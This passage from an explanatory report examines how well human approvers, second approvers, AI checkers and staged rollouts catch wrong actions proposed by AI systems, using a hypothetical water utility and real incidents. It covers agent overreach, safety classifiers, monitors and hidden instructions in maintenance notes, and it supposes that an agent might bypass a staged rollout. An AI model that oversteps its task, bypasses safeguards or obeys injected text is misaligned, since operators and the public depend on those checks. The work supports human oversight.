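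| Review all 500, one minute each, 60% caught | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 h 20 min |
| Review 100, one minute each, 60% caught | 8 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 1 h 40 min |
| Review 100, four minutes each, 85% caught | 8 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 6 h 40 min |

Having fewer gates saves time in both cases, but it reduces errors only if the operator spends some of that time checking more carefully. Here the catch rate has to rise above 75% to beat the original arrangement, and no experiment has shown that four minutes is enough for that. The totals also count all errors equally. If the authority tiers are well chosen, the two wrong proposals that skip the operator are unneeded pump starts, while the eight that the operator sees include the valve closures and chlorine doses. The utility might then reasonably prefer even the second row to the first.

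Sorting can also make the reviewer's job less monotonous. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares having the user approve every action with two ways of asking less often. One uses rules that the user writes beforehand, and the other uses a model that approves some actions and refers the rest to the user. Of 18 actions, the model approved eight and referred ten, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. Overreach would therefore make up 70% of the requests the user reviews, instead of 39% when the user reviews every action. Seven actions are a small test, because a model that missed a third of such cases would still catch all seven about one time in 17.

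### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Telling people to be careful does little. In Skitka's second experiment, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference. Some participants worked in pairs, which did not help either. Ordering people to verify did not clearly help. Participants who received specific training about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the specific training had no effect on errors of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic and conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

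Independent readings are necessary but not enough, since Skitka's students had perfect gauges in front of them and often followed the aid anyway. The utility can make the raw reading harder to ignore by placing it next to the proposal. For a proposal to raise the chlorine dose, the screen would show the analyser's value, the latest hand-held test result and the age of each. The software that fills in these values should read them directly from the plant, as the executor does. The monitor in Hossain and colleagues' design likewise never relies on the agent's description of its own work.

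Stating the consequence of an action is a promising next step. A prompt reading "close valve 12" could add that valve 9 is already shut, so closing valve 12 would leave zone 7 without a supply. Hossain and colleagues' results favour this approach, though the last step in their experiment was uncertain. If their figures held for the 500 daily proposals, replacing the short description with the full display would stop about three more wrong proposals a day, but it would also block about 29 more good ones and add more than two hours of reading.

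The display can also mislead. The volunteers saw only correct statements of consequence, but the software that has to find those consequences detected 89.2% of the violations when Hossain and colleagues tested it. An operator who had learned to trust the statement could miss the rest, which would be an error of omission caused by the display itself. The display also gave no advantage when the violation depended on a link across several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the stated consequence.

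Explanations of the AI system's reasoning have a weaker record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising an agent's work, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had seemed reasonable. The most successful summary listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers then built a display based on these findings, which helped 12 participants find errors faster. Their accuracy hardly changed, however, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Even so, an operator who is more confident in a wrong valve closure is less likely to phone a colleague about it.

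Another remedy is to make the reviewer commit to a judgement before the advice appears. The operator would look at the pressures in zone 7, enter "open", "close" or "leave", and only then see the AI system's proposal for the valve. The evidence for this is indirect. Skitka's unaided students, who had to watch the gauges, missed almost none of the events that the aided students overlooked. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest losses where the machine had taken over the choice of action. None of these experiments tested the remedy on people who approve an agent's actions. This step would take too long for 500 proposals, but it would be practical for the few that affect water quality or close a main.

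A utility can measure its own catch rate most directly by planting errors. Engineers would slip five wrong proposals a day among the real ones and record how many the operators rejected, which would give 50 results after ten days. If operators caught 60% of them, the true rate would probably lie within about 14 percentage points of that figure. The executor must recognise each planted proposal and block it even if the operator approves it. Anthropic kept approvals from running dangerous commands by altering only the text that its testers saw.

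A planted proposal tests only for errors of commission. To test for omissions, the utility would have to hide an alert during a simulated fault and see whether anyone noticed the tank level falling. Planting errors might also keep operators alert by making wrong proposals less rare, but Anthropic's test was designed to measure attention and did not show whether repeated tests improve it. The planted errors also need to resemble real mistakes. If operators learn to spot a chlorine dose that is ten times too high, the utility still won't know whether they would catch one that is 15% too high.

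### What imperfect review is worth

Even a weak human check stops some errors. Suppose the operator who reviews 500 proposals a day catches only one of the ten wrong ones. At \$60 an hour, the review costs \$500 a day, so it pays for itself if the average wrong change would cost more than \$500, leaving aside any good proposals that the operator rejects. One bad valve closure could cost far more. Operators may also know things that sensors don't record, such as whether a repair crew is in the valve chamber. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its own testers' poor results.

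The comparison changes if the approval step leads the utility to drop a stronger limit. An executor that rejects every dose above a fixed maximum is as reliable on the five-hundredth bad proposal as on the first. If managers relax that maximum because "an operator approves everything anyway", they replace a dependable check with one that may catch a tenth of the errors. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to understand this. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, they called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of their answers.

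Approval also makes a named person responsible for each change, a benefit that catch rates do not measure. If a town receives badly treated water, its residents can reasonably expect someone to answer for it. But an operator who had one minute for each of 500 proposals had little chance of finding the wrong one, and the manager who set that workload bears much of the responsibility. The utility's log should therefore record who approved the proposal, what they could see and how long it was open.

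## Does a second approver make decisions safer?

A second reviewer helps only with the errors that the first one misses, and those tend to be the difficult ones. An operator whose only reviewer misses many of an AI system's mistakes will probably consider adding another. According to NDTV, Amazon did so after its outages in March 2026 by having two people review changes to its critical systems.

### Forms of dual approval

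In the simplest form of dual approval, two people of equal standing each receive the proposal, and the executor acts only if both accept it. At the imaginary water utility, two shift operators might both have to approve closing a valve between zones.

Banks often have one person, the maker, prepare an action and another, the checker, review it. If an AI system writes the proposal and one operator accepts it, two parties have handled the change but only one has checked it. A utility that replaces its human maker with an AI system therefore loses a reviewer, even though its written procedure looks the same.

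The second approver can also come from another department, such as a water-quality scientist who has to agree to a higher chlorine dose. The scientist has different knowledge from the operator and is under less pressure to keep the pumps running. But if the operator knows little about chlorine chemistry, only the scientist is competent to check the dose.

A program or a second AI model can check the proposal alongside a person. Either is available all night and does not get tired.

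### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose each of two approvers misses 30% of harmful proposals. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. More generally, if $m$ is each approver's miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two approvers each miss 30% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5% of errors (0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21). The second approver then catches only 35% of the errors the first missed, instead of the 70% expected if their misses were independent.

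Approvers' misses can be correlated even if they never meet, because some errors are harder to see than others. If half of the harmful proposals are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each approver misses 60% of the rest, then each misses 30% overall. Both miss 18% (half of 0.6 × 0.6), twice the 9% (0.3 × 0.3) expected if their misses were uncorrelated.

People may also check less carefully because they know somebody else is checking. If one careful person misses 30% of errors, two relaxed approvers who each miss 50% independently will both miss 25%, which is hardly better. The second approver adds nothing once each misses about 55%, or about 42% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

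In the earlier valve example, one closure in 100 is wrong, each wrong closure costs \$200,000, and each review costs \$300. The table uses these figures to compare two approvers with a single approver who misses 30% of the errors.

| Two approvers | Wrong closures that both miss | Loss the second approver avoids per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Each misses 30%, independently | 9% | \$420 |
| Each misses 30%, correlation 0.5 | 19.5% | \$210 |
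| Each relaxes and misses 50%, independently | 25% | \$100 |
| Each relaxes and misses 50%, correlation 0.5 | 37.5% | −\$150 |

The second review is worth the extra work only in the first arrangement. A second approver also blocks more good proposals. If each approver rejects 2% of good proposals, the pair rejects about 4%.

### Two people watching the same automation

Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the automated aid in the flight simulation. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and also worked through multiplication problems. Solo students and pairs together averaged 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 errors of commission, each out of six. A second person made no significant difference to either.

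If a person alone misses 1.85 of six events (31%), two independent observers should both miss only about 0.6 (10%). Scores varied so much between crews that an improvement of half an error could easily have gone undetected, but a drop from 1.85 to 0.6 probably would not have. The pairs were clearly not acting as independent observers. They shared a screen, and only the pilot could respond.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports that Mosier and colleagues' 2001 study of aircrews also found no obvious advantage for teams. This seems to be the simulation with pilots that Skitka describes as a companion to the student experiment. If so, every crew had two members, and the results show that pairs of pilots make these errors, but not whether a pilot working alone makes more.

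One likely cause is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Cymek and colleagues report that Domeinski and colleagues found it in 2007 among people monitoring automation. Participants who believed a crewmate was watching the same system verified its decisions less often than those who believed they were alone, and were more likely to miss its failures. However, the experiment did not compare a pair's combined performance with one person's, which is the comparison that matters for a control room.

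Cymek, Jahn and Manzey made that comparison in 2016. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system in a simulated chemical plant. Participants had to open two raw readings to verify any one of the system's 144 decisions. The system never failed, so the experiment measured how much participants checked, not how many faults they found.

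Participants working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions on average, while those who believed they shared the job checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, but the difference between that and the 112 checked by one person working alone could have been due to chance.

The researchers conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, but the loss appears smaller in the averages. Two people who each kept up the solo effort and chose independently what to check would have covered about 137 decisions, so the pairs kept roughly half of the possible gain. The loss came from each person checking less. There is no sign that partners neglected the same decisions, because the pairs covered slightly more than the 120 expected from two independent people who each check 85. The gap in effort between people working alone and those with partners also grew during the 48-minute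 session, as the former checked slightly more and the latter slightly less. A night shift lasts far longer, and the experiment cannot show whether the decline would continue.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether people who share a monitoring task do better when they expect feedback on their own performance afterwards. In two experiments, people who expected only their team's result to count found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and even their combined performance was no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and together the pair did better than a single person.

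Loafing could also make larger groups worse than smaller ones. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation from Sagan's 2004 article on nuclear security forces, in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Suppose one person detects 90% of faults and each extra colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two people together then detect about 94%, four detect 91% and five only 83%. A utility should not assume that adding a fourth or fifth approver makes a dangerous command less likely to get through.

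### Checking after somebody else

When two approvers work one after the other, the second has a further reason to check less carefully, because they can see how good the first usually is. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, argue that people's effort in a redundant system depends on how reliable they think the rest of the system is. In a later experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people checked the quality of chemical products after a colleague who made almost no mistakes. Over time, they checked less often than people working alone and missed more of the remaining defects.

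In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied inspections in which a machine checks first and a person second. They asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects already. The researchers had placed the marks themselves, and the robot's inspection was simulated. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session. In the last quarter, the researchers left five defects unmarked.

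Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.30. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture and spent about the same time on it. The researchers suggest that the second group looked at the defects without really taking them in. A utility that records how long an approver keeps a proposal open could therefore miss this kind of lapse.

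A weakened second check may still be worth having. Students working alone found about 80% of all the defects. The robot correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who found 3.3 of the other five and kept the robot's correct marks would bring the total to about 98%. The students were less alert after a good first checker, but the combination was still much better than a person alone. An AI system that screens proposals before the operator sees them could help in the same way, although the operator would be least attentive to the errors the AI had missed.

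The robot's earlier perfect performance may have contributed a good deal to the difference. The difference might be smaller with a robot that made visible mistakes, or with professional inspectors whose jobs depended on the result.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long asked two people to check high-risk medicines, but the evidence for the practice is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors more than single-checking. In the article's own results, the risk of omitted doses was 30% lower where staff had double-checked. Unless prescriptions were randomly assigned to a second check, some other difference between them could explain the lower risk.

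In simulations, double checks have failed even when two people carried them out. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made in ordering or preparing a drug before the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error and approved it. In the other 15, the check apparently didn't cover that step.

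Staff may also skip most of the procedure. In the simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant performed one of the seven items in the double check. More participants checked the dose than any other item, but only 48% did.

It is hard to tell from ordinary practice whether a second check prevents errors. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that those that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with those that double-checked everything. The checks are unlikely to explain this difference, because units with no second check did not differ clearly from those that checked everything. Units may have introduced selective checks because they already had many errors, or units with selective checks may report errors more honestly.

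The results may be disappointing because the second checks were not independent enough. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of how nurses follow these rules, distinguishes independent verification from "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. A nurse who hears "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" is likely to see five millilitres. However, the systematic review on double-checking found that most comparative studies neither defined an independent check nor recorded whether staff performed one. Poor independence is therefore a plausible explanation, but these studies cannot confirm it. The opioid simulation also suggests that some double checks fail simply because people leave most of them out.

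### Citibank and Bybit

Several approvers can all miss an error for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure among people. In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about \$7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent them almost \$900 million of its own money, repaying the whole loan years early. One person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, the staff needed to change three settings in the software, but they changed only one, and all three people thought that was enough. Some lenders refused to return about \$500 million, and Citibank won its claim to the money only on appeal in 2022.

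If three reviewers each missed 30% of errors independently, only 2.7% of errors would get past all three. At Citibank, the third reviewer shared the first one's misunderstanding of the software, so the extra review could not correct it. If the screen had displayed "\$900 million will leave the bank", all three could have recognised the mistake without knowing how the settings worked.

In February 2025, thieves took about \$1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though moving funds out of the wallet required several people to sign. The signers may have understood the system well, but the attackers had tampered with the signing interface. It displayed a routine transfer while the signers authorised a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet. More signers relying on the same display would not have helped. The signers needed a separate device that showed, in readable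 form, what they were about to sign.

The same could happen at the utility if an operator and a colleague both approved a valve closure based on an incorrect summary from the AI system.

### Can a second AI model be the approver?

An automated checker has a better record than people in at least one respect. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89%, and adding the human testers would have raised that only to just under 90%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, a lower share than they caught overall, so those commands seem to have been hard for people too.

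That was a check on plainly dangerous commands. A second language model judging whether a pumping plan is right may make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In another comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

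Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. A utility can therefore expect somewhat fewer shared mistakes if it buys its checking model from another supplier, but it can't assume that two highly accurate models will make different mistakes.

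A checker that compares a proposal with its own answer will accept a wrong proposal only if it has made the same mistake. If it is wrong on half of the cases where the first model failed, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the wrong proposals, not 60%. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

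Some of the agreement among models comes from bad test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 older models on more than 12,000 problems and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had failed independently, even at a rate of 50% each, there would almost certainly have been none. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did on six more. But some of these questions were flawed, and the models agreed because the answer key was wrong. Published correlations may therefore be somewhat too high.

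Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

This is strong evidence against letting models settle a question by majority, where eight mistaken models can outvote seven correct ones, but under dual approval a single objection stops the change. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule requiring all of them to agree would have let through a wrong answer at most 1.6% of the time. It would also have blocked the correct answer whenever even one model got the question wrong, and a utility that used 15 models this way might approve hardly any proposals.

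These measurements all come from exam questions, so they don't give miss rates for valve closures. They do suggest that the best second check on an AI's proposal is something other than another language model. A hydraulic simulation can calculate whether zone 7 will keep its pressure, using readings directly from the plant. The simulation also has errors, such as an outdated pipe map, but their causes differ from those of a language model's errors. Persuasive text also doesn't affect it, whereas an instruction hidden in a maintenance note could mislead two language models that both read the note.

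A human who works beside an AI checker may rely on it. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues call this "algorithmic loafing" in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*. If the checker's verdict appears only after the operator has decided, it can't influence that decision, but the operator may still be less careful knowing that another check is coming.

### How to make two checks independent

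Keeping the approvers apart is not enough. In the 2016 chemical-plant experiment, partitions separated the participants, who were not allowed to talk, yet people with a partner still checked less. The best-supported remedy is to have approvers expect individual feedback. The utility should therefore score each approver separately on planted errors and tell each one the result, instead of reporting only how many errors the pair stopped.

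The approvers also need different evidence. Before they approve a higher chlorine dose, the operator could read the live analyser and the scientist could check a fresh hand-held test, so that a faulty analyser would mislead only one of them. The scientist should calculate the dose from the raw figures before seeing the AI system's number or the operator's answer. Both should see the exact command that the executor will send, on a display that the AI system cannot alter.

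Planted errors can show whether two approvers miss mistakes independently. Suppose each approver misses 15 of 50 planted errors. If their misses are independent, both should miss about four or five of the same errors, while a correlation of 0.5 would give about ten. Fifty errors allow only a rough estimate, but if both approvers miss exactly the same 15, the second has caught nothing that the first missed.

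### The cost of waiting for two people

A second approval adds time even when both people are willing and available. If each approver takes 20 minutes on average to answer, and their response times are independent and follow an exponential distribution (a common model for waiting times), getting both approvals takes 30 minutes on average when both people are asked at once. If the second person can start only after the first has finished, the average is 40 minutes.

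The second person is often unavailable. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists the lack of a second nurse, frequent interruptions and high workloads among the main obstacles to following the rule. The utility's scientist will not normally be in the building at 3 a.m. For predictable changes, the scientist could approve a narrow range of doses in the afternoon and let the operator accept any value within it overnight. For a dose outside that range, the operator would wait for the scientist or phone them.

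When an action is urgent, the delay from adding a second approver can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. In the earlier example of a suspected burst main, the AI system estimated a 90% chance of a burst, and each 20 minutes of waiting added \$30,000 of flood damage. If the utility already waits 20 minutes for one approver, waiting 30 minutes for two adds \$15,000 when the burst is real, or \$13,500 on average. An ordinary needless closure costs \$20,000 and happens in 10% of cases, so the utility should not ask for a second approver, since even a perfect one would save at most \$2,000 on average.

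If the valve also supplies a hospital and a needless closure costs \$1 million, the first approver's 30% miss rate leaves an expected loss of \$30,000. An independent second approver would reduce it to \$9,000, saving \$21,000, which is more than the added flooding from the extra ten minutes would cost. If the two approvers' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second approver would save only \$10,500, which is less than the cost of the added flooding.

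## What does a staged (canary) rollout catch, and what gets past it?

Some faults appear only when a change runs on live equipment, so two approvers can review the change carefully and still miss them. A canary rollout can reveal such faults while they affect only a few machines or customers.

Operators can stage a new version of the AI system or a change that the system makes, such as a new pumping schedule for the whole town. To stage a new version, the imaginary water utility could let it schedule the pumps in one of its twelve zones while the old version runs the other eleven. The utility needs to stage both versions and changes, because a version that passes its canary can still make a bad change later, for instance during its first hard frost.

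The utility can't stage every change, though. If each of 500 daily proposals needed a zone to itself for a day, it could test only 12 of them, with no zone left for comparison. For routine pump starts, it has to rely on the operating envelope instead. Canary rollouts suit larger and less frequent changes, such as a new schedule, a new rule for closing valves or a new version of the AI system.

### How a canary rollout works

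If engineers start a rollout in the quietest zone because it seems safest, and that zone has new pumps and little demand, they won't see a fault that affects old pumps at the evening peak. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that Microsoft built to watch rollouts across its Azure cloud. One of the most common problems the system caught was incompatibility, in which a change that engineers had tested with the latest hardware or software reached machines with older versions. The first group should therefore include some of the old equipment.

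The engineers also need a comparison group that does not get the change. Suppose pumping used 8% more electricity than the day before in the test zone, and 7% more in a similar zone on the old schedule because the day was hot. The new schedule then probably accounts for only about one percentage point. Gandalf makes similar comparisons automatically. If a machine already had a type of fault before an update, Gandalf treats the update as a less likely cause. It also calculates how many of the machines with the fault had it while the update was reaching them. Adding this second comparison raised the accuracy of its alarms by 77%.

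Next, the engineers choose what to measure. For a pumping schedule, they might watch pressures, tank levels, electricity use and customer complaints. They need to update the list regularly because new equipment brings new kinds of fault. Microsoft's engineers can tell Gandalf which faults matter most, and when Li and colleagues removed these settings for newly appearing faults, the share of bad rollouts that Gandalf caught fell by 73%. Software such as Kayenta can also score the results. In a report on the tool, SiliconANGLE (2018) said that engineers commonly judged canaries by looking through logs and graphs, which led to many errors.

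The waiting time has to cover the conditions the change will meet. A pumping schedule needs at least a full day, and preferably a weekend as well, because people use water differently on weekends. Gandalf runs two checks with different time spans. The fast one compares the hour before an update with the hour after it and produces a result in about five minutes. The slow one uses 30 days of data and takes about three hours.

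Finally, the engineers write down the rule for widening the rollout and the readings that will halt it. The utility might expand the rollout from one zone to three and then to all twelve. Azure's updates pass through three early environments, then a lightly used region, a busier one and the remaining regions in two halves. If Gandalf flags an update as harmful, it issues a "no-go" that automatically stops the rollout.

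People can still overrule Gandalf's decision to stop a rollout. In one case, a team insisted that the faults Gandalf had detected were unrelated to its update, and the release manager let the rollout continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage for the same reason. The team then investigated more thoroughly and found that its update was the cause. Because the rollout still had stages to go, the faulty update did not reach most customers.

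### How many units does a canary need?

Suppose a fault shows itself in a share $p$ of all units, such as machines or pumps, and the canary consists of $n$ units picked at random. The chance that at least one of them shows the fault is

$$P(\text{seen}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Units in the canary | Fault in 1% of units | Fault in 0.1% | Fault in 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
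| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

By the rule of thumb used earlier for outages, the canary needs about $3/p$ units for a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects a fraction $p$ of machines. If 1,000 machines show no fault, up to about 0.3% of the rest could still have one, or 24,000 machines in a fleet of eight million.

The utility has only twelve zones. If a new schedule causes trouble in two of them, a canary in one random zone has a 17% chance of revealing it, and a canary in three random zones has a 45% chance. The utility's engineers would do better to pick the zones where they expect trouble.

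The utility should measure its test of a new version of its AI system in decisions rather than zones. If the version gets one decision in 1,000 badly wrong and makes ten a night in the test zone, the utility needs 3,000 decisions, or 300 nights, for a 95% chance of seeing such an error. It could first run the new version in shadow mode, feeding it live data from all twelve zones and recording its decisions without acting on them. That would reach 3,000 decisions in 25 nights, but it wouldn't show how the pumps and pipes would have responded.

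The formula also assumes that one faulty unit is enough to reveal the fault, but real systems have failures all the time. If 1% of machines normally fail in a day and a bad update raises this to 1.5%, engineers need about 7,700 machines in the canary and as many in the comparison group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, 5% of harmless updates would trigger false alarms.

Monitoring more measurements catches more faults but adds false alarms. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless change has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Gandalf uses a much stricter test, treating a reading as abnormal only if it is more than four standard deviations from its forecast. Even so, hourly checks of 2,000 types of fault would produce about three chance anomalies a day if the readings followed a bell curve. Gandalf's comparisons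 between machines keep these anomalies from stopping harmless updates.

### Why some faults do not appear in the canary

When a fault occurs at random, running a small canary for longer can make up for its size. If the fault occurs on average once every 10,000 machine-hours, a canary of 1,000 machines has about a 10% chance of showing it within an hour and a 91% chance within a day.

Other faults take time to develop, no matter how many machines the engineers watch. Li and colleagues describe an update to Azure's network software that skipped one version of the network hardware, so old firmware ran with a new driver. Machines crashed one to three days later. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update while it was still in the canary stage. If that stage had lasted only an hour, the update would have moved to the next stage long before the first crash.

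A staged rollout can also miss a fault that appears only under conditions that don't occur during the test. A pumping schedule that works in May may fail under summer demand, and extending the test helps only if it runs into the summer.

The hardest faults to catch appear only at full scale. Suppose every updated machine fetches its settings from a central server when it restarts, and the server can handle 100 machines a minute. A canary of 50 machines works, but 5,000 machines restarting together overwhelm the server. Similarly, a schedule that starts one extra pump at midnight may be harmless in one zone but overload the utility's electricity supply when all twelve zones follow it. Widening the rollout in small steps gives engineers a chance to see the load rising before it reaches the limit, provided they measure the shared server or supply as well as the units they are changing.

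### Gandalf's record

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf, which halts bad rollouts automatically, caught 155 critical failures during 2018 in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. About one in thirteen of its alarms was false (92.4% precision). They also report that it caught every bad update (100% recall), but this means only that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, so updates that did less harm could have got through.

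For updates to the services that manage the cloud, the paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 bad updates, a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The 99.8% seems to be the share of all roughly 1,200 deployments in which it missed nothing. With so few bad updates, its long-run recall could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. It missed one fault because logs were incomplete, and the other because a faulty component reported a generic timeout instead of a specific error.

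The paper also claims that Gandalf blocked 99.2% of bad rollouts before they reached production. That percentage covers only the rollouts Gandalf flagged as suspicious, so it excludes any bad ones Gandalf missed.

All these figures come from the team behind Gandalf. The system caught 37 of 39 bad updates, a far higher share than the 14% of planted commands that Anthropic's human testers refused, although a crashing machine is easier to recognise than a dangerous line of text. Gandalf also cut deployment times by more than half, partly because managers had to discuss fewer suspicious alarms by email.

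Gandalf's hardest task was identifying which update had caused a failure. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received several on the same day. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder without causing immediate trouble. A customer's later update failed because it needed that folder, and Gandalf wrongly attributed the failure to the customer's update. If AI systems add many more changes, more of them will overlap, making such mistakes more likely. A utility can avoid much of the problem by testing one change at a time in each zone.

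### Changes that skipped the stages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update for its software on Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes it as a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The company did not try the update on a small group first. It relied on testing from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million machines.

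Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed, and people had to fix many of them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the number of Windows machines connected to its service was back to about 99% of its pre-update level by 29 July, ten days later. Even a small canary would probably have prevented most of this, because the fault appeared when a machine loaded the file. If only one machine in 100 had crashed, a canary of 300 machines would have had a 95% chance of including at least one crash.

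Google staged part of the change behind its outage of 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reproduces Google's report. In late May, Google added a feature to Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to its cloud is allowed. The new code went out region by region without trouble, because the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change. A policy change of that kind came two weeks later and contained blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

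Google had built an emergency off control, called a "red button", for the new code. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a shared database, and full recovery took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The bad data had spread in seconds, so even an off control built in advance came too late to contain it.

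A utility could repeat this mistake with an AI system by testing a new version zone by zone for weeks, then editing an instruction or demand forecast that all twelve zones use at once. The edit needs its own staged rollout, because it can trigger a fault that the earlier test could not have revealed.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. By its own account, a change to database permissions roughly doubled the size of a file that helps its network recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare regularly sent a fresh copy of the file to all its servers. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that read it, and the software failed across the network.

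### Health checks that passed a bad change

Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' sites, had two outages in October 2025 despite having staged rollouts and health checks. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that Microsoft rolled out different kinds of change at very different speeds.

| Kind of change | Speed of rollout before the outages |
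|---|---|
| The service's own software | About 2–3 weeks |
| Security data, such as signatures of known attacks | Daily, with over 12 hours of waiting |
| Customers' settings | 5–10 minutes |

Both outages began with customers' settings. On 7 October, a customer's change exposed a defect that produced faulty data, which the protection system blocked. Two days later, engineers bypassed that system while cleaning up the stuck data by hand, and the data reached live servers and crashed some of them. Microsoft puts the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. An AI agent told to clear a stuck update might take the same shortcut, so its credential should let it restart the staged process but not bypass it.

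On 29 October, the settings went through every stage. The servers loaded them, passed their health checks and reported success. A clean-up task then hit another defect and crashed the servers. By then the settings had reached the whole network, and the system had saved them as the "last known good" version it would use for a rollback. The disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites, according to InfoQ (2025).

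Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Azure Front Door* that recovery was slow partly because another defect made servers discard their stored copies of customers' settings. The servers had to rebuild hundreds of thousands of them, which took about four and a half hours. For the utility, the safest precaution is to keep several older schedules and to treat a new one as safe to return to only after it has run for, say, a full week. It can extend the new schedule to more zones before then, as long as the older schedules remain available.

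Microsoft had a related failure in another service on 30 September 2026. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a temporary restriction had held back updates to the gateways that connect customers' networks to the cloud. When it expired, many updates resumed within a short time. The restarting gateways sent so many requests for their settings that they overwhelmed a shared service, which an earlier change had already slowed.

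Gateways have backups, and an update should reach the backup only after the first gateway has recovered. But the health check passed gateways that did not yet have their settings, so the update went on to the backups and some customers lost both gateways. Their connections returned after about 30 minutes, when the gateways timed out and loaded locally stored settings. Other problems continued, and the incident lasted 5 hours and 45 minutes and affected 33 regions.

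Health checks can even prolong an outage when they trigger automatic repairs. The day before one Azure outage, a software deployment in a Swedish region had increased traffic to an internal service about twentyfold. Servers that could not connect to their database failed a health check, and the system restarted them, leaving fewer to carry the load. The outage lasted almost six hours. Engineers linked it to the deployment only after the service had recovered, but an automatic halt would have required making that link within minutes.

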